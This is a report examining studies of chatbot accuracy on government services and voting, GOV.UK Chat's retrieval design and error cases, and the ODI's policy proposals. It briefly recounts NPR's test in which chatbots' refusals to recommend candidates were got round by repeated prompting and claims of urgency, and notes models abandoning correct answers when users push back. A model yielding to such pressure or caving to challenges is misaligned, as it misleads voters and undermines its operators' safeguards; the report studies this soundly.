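AI companies often object that testing a model through an API doesn't show what their customers see. They did so after a trial by the fact-checking charity Full Fact earlier in 2026. Models made dozens of major errors in that trial when assessing false claims, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

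OpenAI replied that Full Fact had not tested the typical experience of using ChatGPT. It also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers. It said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, they were "consistently debunked".

Google's retest is some evidence that the product did better, but the company was checking its own product after Full Fact had told it about the errors. The website may also have used a newer model than the API test, in which case the difference wouldn't show that using the API caused the errors. Full Fact and other researchers can't tell which version of a model people are using in an app or online.

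Another study, however, offers some evidence that a chatbot's answers are similar through an API and on the web. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit, commissioned a study of chatbots' answers to voters that partly used an API. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG responded that it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the web and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. This was an internal comparison of one company's model, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of other companies' models.

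Two products from the same company can differ as well. *Can you trust AI*, a test by the UK consumer organisation Which?, compared Google's Gemini chatbot with its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and found that they didn't work in the same way. A score for "Gemini" in the ODI's test therefore doesn't necessarily apply to either product.

### Full Fact's repeated questions

The closest British follow-up to the ODI's test is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the charity Full Fact in October 2026. Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, from the trade publication Disrupts, gives the number of models as five.

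For this first report, people marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed whether the answers were accurate and up to date, open about their sources and uncertainty, consistent over time, and balanced on democratically important subjects.

Full Fact's method avoids two of the main weaknesses in the ODI's. People marked the answers, so the results don't depend on a small judge model, and Full Fact published its 22 benchmark answers for anyone to check. But Full Fact asked only 22 questions. If five models answered all of them every day, it would have collected about 7,700 answers, slightly more than the number of questions the ODI put to most of its models. Asking a question 70 times shows how stable a model's answer is, but not how well the model would answer the thousands of questions that Full Fact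 didn't ask.

The charity calls the overall picture "mixed". On many of the questions, the answers were reliable and accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive subjects. The failures were of four kinds:

- Models gave outdated figures or policies as if they were current.
- Several described the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.
- They were uneven in how clearly they attributed claims to sources.
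- In a handful of cases their answers were inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

The second of these is the mistake Qwen3-32B made about the maternity grant in the ODI's test. Full Fact's finding makes it much less likely that only small models like Qwen3-32B make this mistake. It doesn't show how common the mistake is across public services, because Full Fact chose its questions partly for their civic importance.

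A broad answer that ignores differences between the four nations will still be right for many readers, because most people in the UK live in England. A chatbot that always gave the English rule could therefore score well on average while regularly misinforming people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The trade press headline was harsher than the findings, as with the ODI's research. Disrupts wrote that the chatbots "fail civic fact tests", although Full Fact found that they answered many of its questions accurately. Full Fact plans further assessments over the next year, which should show whether the weaknesses remain as companies update their products.

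### Right once or right every time?

The ODI's test could not show whether a model that answered a question correctly would do so again. Researchers at Google measured this on a different kind of question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

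The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five got each family right at least once. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

Arithmetic explains much of the drop from the best models' accuracy to their consistency. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each of four tries, it will be right on all four about 89% of the time.

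If a chatbot gets 90% of answers right and its mistakes are independent, a person who asks it four questions about a benefit has about a 66% chance of getting four correct answers. The mistakes are probably not independent, because a model that has learned one rule about a benefit wrongly may be wrong about related rules too. More people would then get every answer right, but those who got a wrong answer would be more likely to get several.

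We can infer little about questions on gov.uk from the percentages in *Humanity's First Exam*, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in interpreting images. They also found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

### Questions about voting

Questions about how to vote in the US are similar to UK citizens' questions about public services. The answers include deadlines and documents, the rules vary from state to state, and someone can lose their vote because of a mistake. Several groups tested chatbots on these questions before the November 2026 midterm elections.

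IFPG's study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting arrangements in data from October were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. In one case, Claude gave later registration deadlines for a Michigan district than the real ones. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers questions about elections.

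The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a higher rate of faulty answers but used a wider definition. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD put the share that could seriously mislead someone at 12%, because most of the other faulty answers were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline or a way to prove one's identity. The full dataset had 2,400 answers, 400 from each model. ISD tailored some questions to ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change.

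GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in ISD's study. Another model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late, among other errors. The wrong date is a simpler mistake than any of the four the ODI published, and a voter who believed it would have missed the election.

Chatbots refuse some questions about elections, although the models in the ODI's test hardly ever declined to answer. When the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, tested chatbots on the 2024 UK general election, Gemini often declined. The institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that ChatGPT-4o generally answered and was correct 78% of the time.

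Such refusals seem to reflect company policy more than a model's uncertainty about the answer, and users can sometimes get around them. In NPR's own test, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four supplied lists after two or three prompts, which often included saying that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the test had deliberately sought this response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Companies could presumably make their chatbots cautious about benefits too, but the ODI wants models to decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, which is harder.

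### Travel rules

Which? found mistakes closer to those in the ODI's press release. According to Which?, Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. Meta's chatbot gave the wrong time limits and amounts for delay compensation. ChatGPT said travel insurance was compulsory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, but only people travelling on a visa are legally required to have it.

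The refund and insurance answers have the same fault as the ODI's examples. Refunds and compulsory insurance both exist, but the chatbots applied them to people or situations that the rules don't cover. The ODI's models answered without a search tool, but that may not fully explain their mistakes, because the Which? results show that ordinary users of well-known chatbots have met the same kind of error.

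### Why the error rates can't be compared

These studies counted different things as faults, as the table shows.

| Source | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bot Mutiny, on IFPG's study | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Reuters Institute, ChatGPT-4o only | Partly correct or false | 22% |
| CyberScoop, on States United's follow-up | Factual error | 0% |
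| CyberScoop, ChatGPT's lists of candidates | Incomplete | 88.9% |

The last two rows come from the same research project, so a journalist could cite that project to report either that chatbots no longer make mistakes about voting or that they nearly always do. The ODI's F1@K differs from the other measures because it isn't a share of faulty answers.

The format of a question can affect a model's score as much as the subject does. On PubHealthBench, the test built from UK Health Security Agency guidance, the best models got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 75% when it had to write its own answer.

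Answer length also affects the results. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a test of chatbots on news and current affairs in which about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number. If each claim in an answer had a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 27 claims would have a 42% chance, even though its individual claims were just as accurate.

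Answer length may help explain why Claude's results vary so much between studies. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average in the ODI's test, where its long answers may have helped it. Forum AI found at least one error in 41% of Claude's answers, compared with 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini and 43% for Grok, and IFPG also found more errors from Claude than from ChatGPT. The studies used different questions and probably different versions of Claude, so length is only one possible reason. Given these conflicting results, the ODI's ranking isn't a reliable guide to choosing a chatbot for questions about benefits.

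People marked the answers in Full Fact's study, while Forum AI and the ODI used models. Forum AI says its specially calibrated models agreed with its experts much better than ordinary models did. This is another reason to be cautious about the ODI's marking, which used an ordinary Llama model.

### Do people notice wrong answers?

The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the person believes it and acts on it, which none of these tests measured. The estimates that 5.9% or 12% of answers could mislead a voter are the researchers' own judgements of the answers.

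Computer Weekly reported that the ODI's research also found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems in general. They may miss the signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Majithia and colleagues suggest that long answers make this worse by overwhelming the reader. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a long answer might also contain the detail that alerts someone to a mistake.

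Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a poor way to check its answer. The 15 models in the climate research abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, so a changed answer doesn't show that the first one was wrong.

Following a link to the official page is a much better check, but people may not do it. Majithia and colleagues cite research by Chapekis and Lieb at the Pew Research Center, who found that people searching with Google open links less often when they see an AI-written summary. Many people in the JUSTICE survey consulted other sources as well as a chatbot, but they had legal disputes and so had a strong reason to check. Someone asking a quick question about a deadline has less reason to look further, particularly if the answer sounds right.

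A controlled experiment could measure how chatbot answers affect people's choices. Researchers could give people the same problem, such as working out which maternity payment to claim in Scotland, and randomly assign each person a correct chatbot answer, a faulty one or only a link to gov.uk. They could then record how many people in each group chose the right payment, and how many of those given the faulty answer opened an official page before deciding.

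## Does a chatbot confined to gov.uk do better?

The government's own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers only from guidance on gov.uk, which should prevent some of the mistakes that models make when they answer from memory. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, reports that the chatbot's answers are 90% accurate. But tax specialists who tried it in May 2026 got one wrong answer and one misleading one. The 90% figure also doesn't show whether GOV.UK Chat does better than the models in the ODI's test, because GDS used different questions and marked the answers differently.

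### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

Suppose a pregnant woman in Glasgow asks GOV.UK Chat, "Can I get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland?" Qwen3-32B gave a wrong answer on this subject in the ODI's test. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the chatbot's official technical record, describes how it handles a question like hers.

The software first checks her question for patterns that suggest personal data, such as an @ sign with text on both sides (an email address) or a string of 16 digits (a bank card number). If it finds one, it rejects the question and shows her the reason. A name has no such pattern and could get through, although a later check should stop the chatbot from repeating it in an answer.

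According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a model then separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that gov.uk can answer, and chooses how to respond to each. It can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. A separate check blocks harmful or inappropriate questions.

The woman's question is clear, so the software searches gov.uk for relevant text. GDS has used page headings to split about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages. Another model, Amazon's Titan, has turned each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Titan does the same to the question, and the software picks out the passages whose lists match most closely. It could therefore find the page about the grant even if she had asked about "money for a new baby". The software also ranks more current and more relevant types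 of document higher in the results.

The chatbot sends the question and the best passages to a Claude model, which writes an answer. A model checks this draft for problems such as unsuitable language or personal advice before the woman sees it. The finished answer links to the gov.uk pages it is based on, so she can check it.

This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because the software retrieves relevant text and the model generates an answer from it. Claude doesn't need to have learned in training that the grant isn't available in Scotland, because the software can give it the page with that rule. When a department changes a page, gov.uk's publishing system sends the new version to the search index, and later answers can use it without anyone retraining the model.

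GDS instructs Claude to ignore what it learned in training, but a model can fail to follow an instruction. GDS says the final check covers advice, language, tone and quality, but it doesn't describe a step that compares every claim in the answer with the retrieved passages.

According to the technical record from October 2025, the chatbot used Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the eleven models the ODI tested. The chatbot may now use a different model, because GDS designed the system so that it could switch to newer ones, and in its 2026 posts GDS refers only to "Claude" or "Anthropic models".

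GOV.UK Chat also can't access everything the government publishes. According to its privacy notice, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the chatbot has no access to separate government websites such as the Office for National Statistics's, to online services such as Universal Credit accounts, or to anything people have entered in an application. It could tell the woman in Glasgow to apply for Scotland's Pregnancy and Baby Payment, which gov.uk mentions, but it may not be able to tell her how much she would get, because the current rates are on mygov.scot.

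### From the first experiment to 90%

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first chatbot prototype in July 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later tried it with 1,000 invited users. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reports that the answers fell short of the accuracy gov.uk needs, but gives no percentage. In a few cases the chatbot made things up, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. It also failed to answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for it to process, which is one reason GDS now splits pages into passages.

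Two public pilots followed. The first began in November 2024 with a web version for people who use gov.uk to run a business (Government Digital Service, *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). 10,136 people asked it 23,838 questions. In the second, in October 2025, 641 people using a test version of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks.

In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reported that accuracy had risen from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90% across all topics. It credited both its data scientists and better models. GDS didn't date the 76% figure or confirm that the two figures came from similar questions, so a change in what people asked could explain part of the rise.

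GDS counts an answer as accurate only if subject specialists and automated tools find that it meets all the standards for content published on gov.uk. It says that the "inaccurate" answers often dealt with only part of the question, so fewer than 10% of answers contained a false statement, but it doesn't give the number. GDS assesses accuracy and completeness separately, so it could presumably publish a figure for each. The difference matters because users may be more likely to realise they need to look further when an answer is incomplete than when it is false.

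GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, then about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9% got an inaccurate one and 12% got none. Declining questions is reasonable if the chatbot would otherwise get them wrong. The models the ODI tested, by comparison, declined about 0.5% of questions.

Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds. GDS found that people were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers, but it chose accuracy over speed. It is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest. It would then have to redesign some of its safety checks, because the final check now runs before the user sees any of the answer.

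Greater accuracy doesn't seem to have made users much happier. In the first experiment, nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%, but these appear to come from only 45 responses, so the true figures could easily be 13 or 14 percentage points higher or lower. GDS's user research for the first pilot found that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing gov.uk, but comparable to using the site's search box.

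GDS also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants. That comparison would matter most to someone choosing between it and ChatGPT, but GDS doesn't name the assistants or give their scores. When a member of the House of Lords asked how accurate the chatbot was, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, cited user testing and "independent evaluation" but gave no figure and didn't identify the evaluators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

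### Can we compare the 90% with the ODI's scores?

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average F1@K in the ODI's test, at 0.873. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is not directly comparable, because it is the share of answers that GDS's assessors rated accurate, while the ODI's figure is an average score that gives partial credit.

If a reference answer has nine facts and a chatbot gives all nine plus one false claim, its answer gets an F1@K of 0.95, but GDS would count it as inaccurate. A chatbot that answered every question this way would average 0.95 on the ODI's measure and 0% on GDS's.

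An answer that GDS's assessors could rate accurate can also lose marks on the ODI's test. If it covers all eight facts in a reference answer and adds four true details that the reference leaves out, its F1@K is only 0.8. GOV.UK Chat would probably lose marks this way, because it combines material from several pages, while each of the ODI's reference answers comes from a single page. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), GDS gives the example of a new parent who asks what help is available and gets one answer that covers support from HMRC, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education.

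People in GDS's pilots wrote their own questions, while the ODI gave Qwen each answer and had it write the question. The ODI also relied on a small judge model to mark the responses, while GDS used specialists as well as automated tools.

A fair comparison would ask every system the same questions in the same week. It could use real questions from GOV.UK Chat's users, with personal details removed, and a sample from the ODI's dataset. Specialists would mark the answers against the current gov.uk pages without knowing which system wrote them. They would count false statements, missing conditions and refusals separately.

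The test should also include the model behind GOV.UK Chat in three forms: on its own, with ordinary web search, and with GDS's retrieval system. Otherwise, a good result might only show that GDS had chosen a good model. Telling 90% accuracy from 85% would take roughly 700 questions for each system, or fewer if the researchers compared the systems question by question.

GDS could test GOV.UK Chat on the ODI's questions with its existing software tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, which puts a set of questions to the chatbot and compares the results with expected answers. The tool's automated measures include factual precision and factual recall, the two measures that F1@K combines, but GDS hasn't included scores for either in its account of the pilots. GDS had not made its own test questions and ideal answers public when it published the technical record.

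### Launch and use

The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and announced it on 14 May. GDS says more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in those seven weeks, or about 300 a day. People asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The government's helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, so the chatbot was not yet handling enough questions to make much difference to them.

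The app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the announcement, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so about 1.4% of them (7,800 people) had tried the chatbot. Users have to opt in to the chatbot, and most may not have known about it. GDS's August update, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), has no newer usage figures.

In March, GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot on the gov.uk website later in 2026. By May it said only that it would "explore" this "in the future". The website has a far larger audience, with more than 11 million visitors a week in 2024. If one in a hundred asked the chatbot one question a week, and it answered with 90% accuracy, it would give about 11,000 inaccurate or incomplete answers a week.

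In the chatbot's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall promised "clear, reliable information", but GDS still called the chatbot "experimental" in August. The app warns new users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the sources.

These warnings matter more for an official chatbot than for most others, because people trust gov.uk. The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users in early tests believed the answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from gov.uk. Others thought that they would notice any mistake, or that it would result from how they had worded the question. After GDS redesigned the introduction, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. GDS has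 since shortened the introduction for the app, and its August post doesn't report whether people understand the new version as well.

### The tax group's test

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, tested the chatbot on common tax questions in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

The first answer was good. LITRG asked whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to do a tax return. The chatbot correctly replied that HMRC expects people to register for Self Assessment if their savings income is over £10,000, and that £5,000 is below this. It added that other circumstances could still require a return, and explained how HMRC collects tax from people who don't complete one.

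The second was wrong. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot said it wouldn't. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who bought a house to rent out for £150,000 and gave it to their sister when it was worth £250,000 would normally have a gain of £100,000, even though they received no money. Anyone who relied on the chatbot's answer could give away the house and only later discover that they owed tax.

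The third answer was misleading. LITRG asked whether a pensioner with a £33,000 pension would have to repay a winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But repayment depends on total taxable income, and the limit is £35,000, so a pensioner who also had £3,000 in rental income would be over it. The chatbot then suggested checking total income and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worried that people would read only the first line.

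The question mentioned a pension but not total income, which was enough to show that the chatbot's "No" might be wrong. GDS had already enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions, but LITRG doesn't report that it asked one here. A correct answer, "No, unless you have more than £2,000 of other taxable income", would have been almost as short as the chatbot's first line.

The answer also shows how hard it is to separate information from advice. GDS designed the chatbot not to give advice, and one of its checks is supposed to catch any it produces anyway. Yet the chatbot applied a rule to one person's pension and told them what they did or didn't have to do, which many people would reasonably take as advice.

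LITRG thought its results suggested accuracy below 90% for tax questions, but noted that it had tested far fewer questions than GDS. It doesn't say how many questions it asked or how many answers were wrong, so its test shows what kinds of error remain but not how common they are. Tax may also be harder than other subjects, because exceptions and thresholds affect so many of the answers. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so GDS could help by publishing accuracy figures for each topic.

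### Which errors does retrieval remove?

The table applies what GDS has published about the system to errors from LITRG's test and from tests of other chatbots and models.

| Cause of the error | Example | With retrieval from gov.uk |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned an old rule | Giving £100 as the penalty for a late Company Tax Return, which is now £200 | Mostly removed, if the search finds the current page |
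| Another website has a different figure | An old rate for Scotland's baby payment on a council's page | Removed, but so is access to the correct rate on mygov.scot |
| The model misremembers a condition | Guardian's Allowance and other benefits for the child | Less likely, because the model can read the condition |
| The search misses an important passage | Finding a rule but not the exception for Scotland | Remains |
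| The model applies a rule to the wrong people | Possibly the house given to a sister | Remains |
| The question leaves out a relevant fact | A charity's legal form, or a pensioner's other income | Remains, unless the chatbot asks or covers each case |

Retrieval helps most when the answer is a single fact, such as the £10,000 limit for savings income, on a page that is easy to find. It helps less when the answer depends on several conditions, because the search has to find all of them and the model has to apply them correctly. If a page gives a rule in one section and an exception in another, the software may retrieve only the rule. Keeping the page's headings with each passage reduces this risk. GDS is still working on its search.

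LITRG's test can't show which step caused the wrong answer about the house. The search may have missed the passage about gifts at market value, or the model may have misread it. The chatbot might also have found the rule for gifts between husband and wife, which don't normally lead to an immediate tax bill, and applied it to a sister. GDS could find out by checking which passages the software retrieved. The remedy would depend on the cause, since a better model might give the same wrong answer if the search failed.

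Retrieval also gives the chatbot a better basis for declining a question. GOV.UK Chat can check whether its search found anything relevant, while a model that answers from memory has to estimate whether its answer is reliable. If gov.uk covers only part of a question, GDS has designed the chatbot to give a partial answer. But this doesn't help when the search finds an irrelevant passage that looks relevant, because the chatbot can then give a wrong answer that appears to have a source.

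### America.gov and the limits of official sources

The White House launched a similar chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. Built with Google as a technology partner, it draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Like GOV.UK Chat, it answers questions but can't yet submit applications for users.

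Céline Gounder, a doctor and the medical correspondent of CBS News, asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026). She found that it got some things right and others wrong. The chatbot is supposed to answer "only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who has a long association with anti-vaccine activists. If an agency publishes something false about vaccines, a chatbot that retrieves it accurately will repeat the error.

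The people who run an official chatbot can also change what it will discuss. The US government's chatbot, America.gov, at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The chatbot continued to contradict other claims Trump had made.

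Questions about driving tests and tax returns are much less political, and gov.uk is usually the best available source on them. But GOV.UK Chat will repeat any mistake on the gov.uk pages it retrieves. GDS's assessors might not notice, because they check facts against gov.uk. The mistake would also count as correct on the ODI's benchmark if it was in the reference answer.

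## What does the ODI want governments to do, and would it help?

The Open Data Institute (ODI) wants governments to avoid long contracts with one AI supplier, consider smaller models and invest in independent benchmarks. It also wants chatbots to tell users when they don't have an answer and to give short answers based on official sources, and it wants governments to publish those sources in forms that software can use easily. Governments can do only some of this themselves. For example, the Government Digital Service (GDS) can make GOV.UK Chat more cautious, but only OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT.

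### Long contracts and smaller models

Majithia and colleagues warn that committing to one model for a long time could be "extremely detrimental" if other models overtake it. On its web page for the research, the Open Data Institute (ODI) says governments should avoid this "vendor lock-in" "at all costs". Computer Weekly quoted Elena Simperl, the ODI's director of research, as saying that the findings "emphasise the need for vendor lock-in". This appears to be a mistake, since the same article reports her warning against long contracts.

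Several models had similar average scores in the ODI's test, so a government could probably switch between them without losing much accuracy. But the ODI tested the models only once, so its results don't show how often the best model changes. If the leading models' scores stay similar, a government also loses little accuracy by keeping the model it has. The case against long contracts then depends more on price and bargaining power, which the ODI didn't study.

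"At all costs" also leaves out the work of switching models. A team that switches has to repeat its accuracy and safety tests and may need to rewrite its instructions. A longer contract might also get the team a lower price.

A government can become dependent on a supplier even without a long contract. The Government Digital Service designed GOV.UK Chat so that it could change models, but it runs the service on Amazon's cloud and uses an Amazon model to search gov.uk. Replacing the Anthropic model that writes the answers might be fairly easy, but a new search model would have to process all the gov.uk text again, because each search model represents text in its own way.

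At the ODI's launch event, someone asked whether the government should build its own systems or rely on commercial ones. Richard Pope, a researcher at the Bennett School of Public Policy, replied that it needed to be cautious about "dependency and sovereignty", according to Computer Weekly. He also said AI projects should start small, grow gradually and share what they learn. The Government Digital Service (GDS) did start small with GOV.UK Chat, though it could share more of its test questions and results. GDS also planned to update the government's advice on buying AI in April 2026, according to its *Guidance for AI adoption*. That advice would be an obvious place for rules on contract length.

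Smaller models could reduce dependence too, because many of them can run on a department's own computers. The ODI recommends considering them because they scored about as well as some larger models in its test. But all four wrong answers it published came from small models, and it gave no prices to support its claim that they cost less.

The test also measured answers from memory. In an official chatbot that supplies the model with text from gov.uk, the model's main job would be to apply the rules correctly, often several at once. To find out whether a small model can do this well, a department would have to try different models in its own system.

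### When is no answer better than a wrong one?

The ODI argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" when people ask about government services. Majithia and colleagues are more careful in the paper, writing that declining to answer protects people from wrong information, but that models aren't useful if they decline too often, because people have to find the answer themselves. They don't suggest how often a model should decline.

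An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 people who are entitled to a £500 grant ask a chatbot about it. If the chatbot answers everyone, it gets 900 answers right and 100 wrong. A more cautious version declines 150 of the questions, of which it would have got 60 wrong and 90 right. It therefore gives only 40 wrong answers, but it turns away 90 people whom it would have helped.

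If we assume that everyone who gets a right answer receives the grant, people whom the chatbot turns away either find the right answer elsewhere and receive it, or give up and lose £500.

| Cost of each wrong answer | Share of people turned away who give up | Total loss if it answers everyone | Total loss if it declines 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 (the person never claims) | 10% | £50,000 | £27,500 |
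| £500 (the person never claims) | 50% | £50,000 | £57,500 |
| £20 (the person wastes time on the wrong form, then claims) | 10% | £2,000 | £8,300 |
| £1,000 (the person never claims and pays for unnecessary legal help) | 50% | £100,000 | £77,500 |

If a wrong answer costs £500, declining to answer is better only if fewer than 40% of the people turned away give up. If it costs £20, answering everyone is better even if only 10% give up.

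For a single question, the chatbot should decline if:

chance of being wrong × cost of a wrong answer > average cost of being turned away

If a wrong answer costs someone £500, and 10% of the people the chatbot turns away give up and lose the same amount, being turned away costs £50 on average. The chatbot should then decline to answer when its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If half the people turned away give up, it should decline only when that chance is above 50%.

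The chatbot also has to decline the questions it would get wrong. If it declined 150 at random, it would avoid only about 15 wrong answers and withhold about 135 right ones. In the first row of the table, the total loss would then be £50,000, the same as if it had answered everyone. The ODI's test can't show how well models would choose which questions to decline, because the models it tested declined so few.

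"No advice is better than bad advice" is therefore a good rule when mistakes do serious harm and other help is easy to find. The government says in *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* that helplines and other support will remain available alongside GOV.UK Chat. That makes it safer for the chatbot to decline a question, as long as people can get through to other help. People with little time or confidence are probably the most likely to give up, so they could still suffer serious losses even if the average loss is low.

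A chatbot that declines to answer a question can still help by telling people where to look. If it isn't sure whether a maternity grant covers Scotland, it can link to the official page and explain that the answer depends on where the person lives. On its web page, the ODI similarly calls for clear information about the risk of wrong answers and about who can help.

### Short answers from official sources

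The ODI wants chatbots to keep to the information on gov.uk because a long answer can make the important facts hard to find or include unreliable information. But some models in its test scored lower when they wrote less, so just telling a chatbot to be brief may not help.

Short answers can also leave out conditions. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment, for example, began with a plain "No" and gave the income condition only later. A better instruction would require the first sentence to include any condition that could change the answer, even if that makes the sentence longer.

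Majithia and colleagues score answers as best when they closely match gov.uk, but they also acknowledge that chatbots are most useful when they draw on many sources to give people "the complete picture". For example, someone who thinks a department has wrongly refused them a benefit may want a charity's advice on challenging the decision as well as the department's own explanation. A general chatbot could give the official rules first, then add advice from other sources and label it as such.

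### What is machine-readable information?

The gov.uk page about the Sure Start Maternity Grant is easy for a person to read, but software has to work out the facts from its sentences. A machine-readable version would also store each fact under a label. It might look like this:

- Name: Sure Start Maternity Grant
- Amount: £500
- Not available in: Scotland
- Alternative in Scotland: Pregnancy and Baby Payment
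- Date of last change: (a date)

A chatbot's software could then check the country before the model wrote anything. The date would help it choose between old and new amounts.

The ODI was already calling for this kind of publishing in 2024, when it urged the government to make its data "AI-ready" and to invest in models that developers had adapted and audited for public information. *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider* (Majithia and Simperl, 2024) describes two experiments behind this advice.

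In the first, they made five small models "unlearn" about 20 government web pages on welfare. Models are trained to predict text, and unlearning adjusts them to predict chosen pages worse. It is meant to leave their predictions of other text about the same. Majithia and Simperl compared the models' answers to 18 questions about welfare before and after unlearning. Errors of knowledge rose by 42.6% on average.

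Unlearning made answers about how Universal Credit and Child Benefit affect each other much worse, but didn't change those about mental health support for veterans. Majithia and Simperl also counted how many of the first ten non-government Google results could answer each question, and found that unlearning worsened answers more when few of them could. They concluded that government pages matter most to models on subjects that other websites rarely cover.

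This is plausible, but the experiment may exaggerate the effect. The researchers used text from a single Wikipedia article on English constitutional law to protect the models' other knowledge, so unlearning could also have damaged what the models had learned from charities or newspapers about benefits. The only control question was about welfare in the United States, so it wouldn't have revealed such damage.

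Majithia also marked all 190 answers alone, and at least one mark was wrong. In an answer printed in the paper, a model wrote that Universal Credit falls by the amount of a family's Child Benefit. Majithia marked the answer as accurate, but Child Benefit doesn't count as income for Universal Credit.

The second experiment tested whether small models could recall figures from data.gov.uk, the government's site for datasets. One question was about the rate at which police stopped and searched Black people in England and Wales. The models gave the right figure in only 5 of 195 tests, and all 5 were about the share of households with a working smoke alarm. Majithia and Simperl concluded that data.gov.uk was not a source of data for AI.

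That conclusion is too strong, because a model can fail to reproduce a number that was in its training data. Two of the three model families also did badly on the control questions, which covered widely reported figures such as the Bank of England's interest rate. Majithia and Simperl acknowledge this weakness and say they would have liked to test larger models such as GPT-4o.

### What has the government done since?

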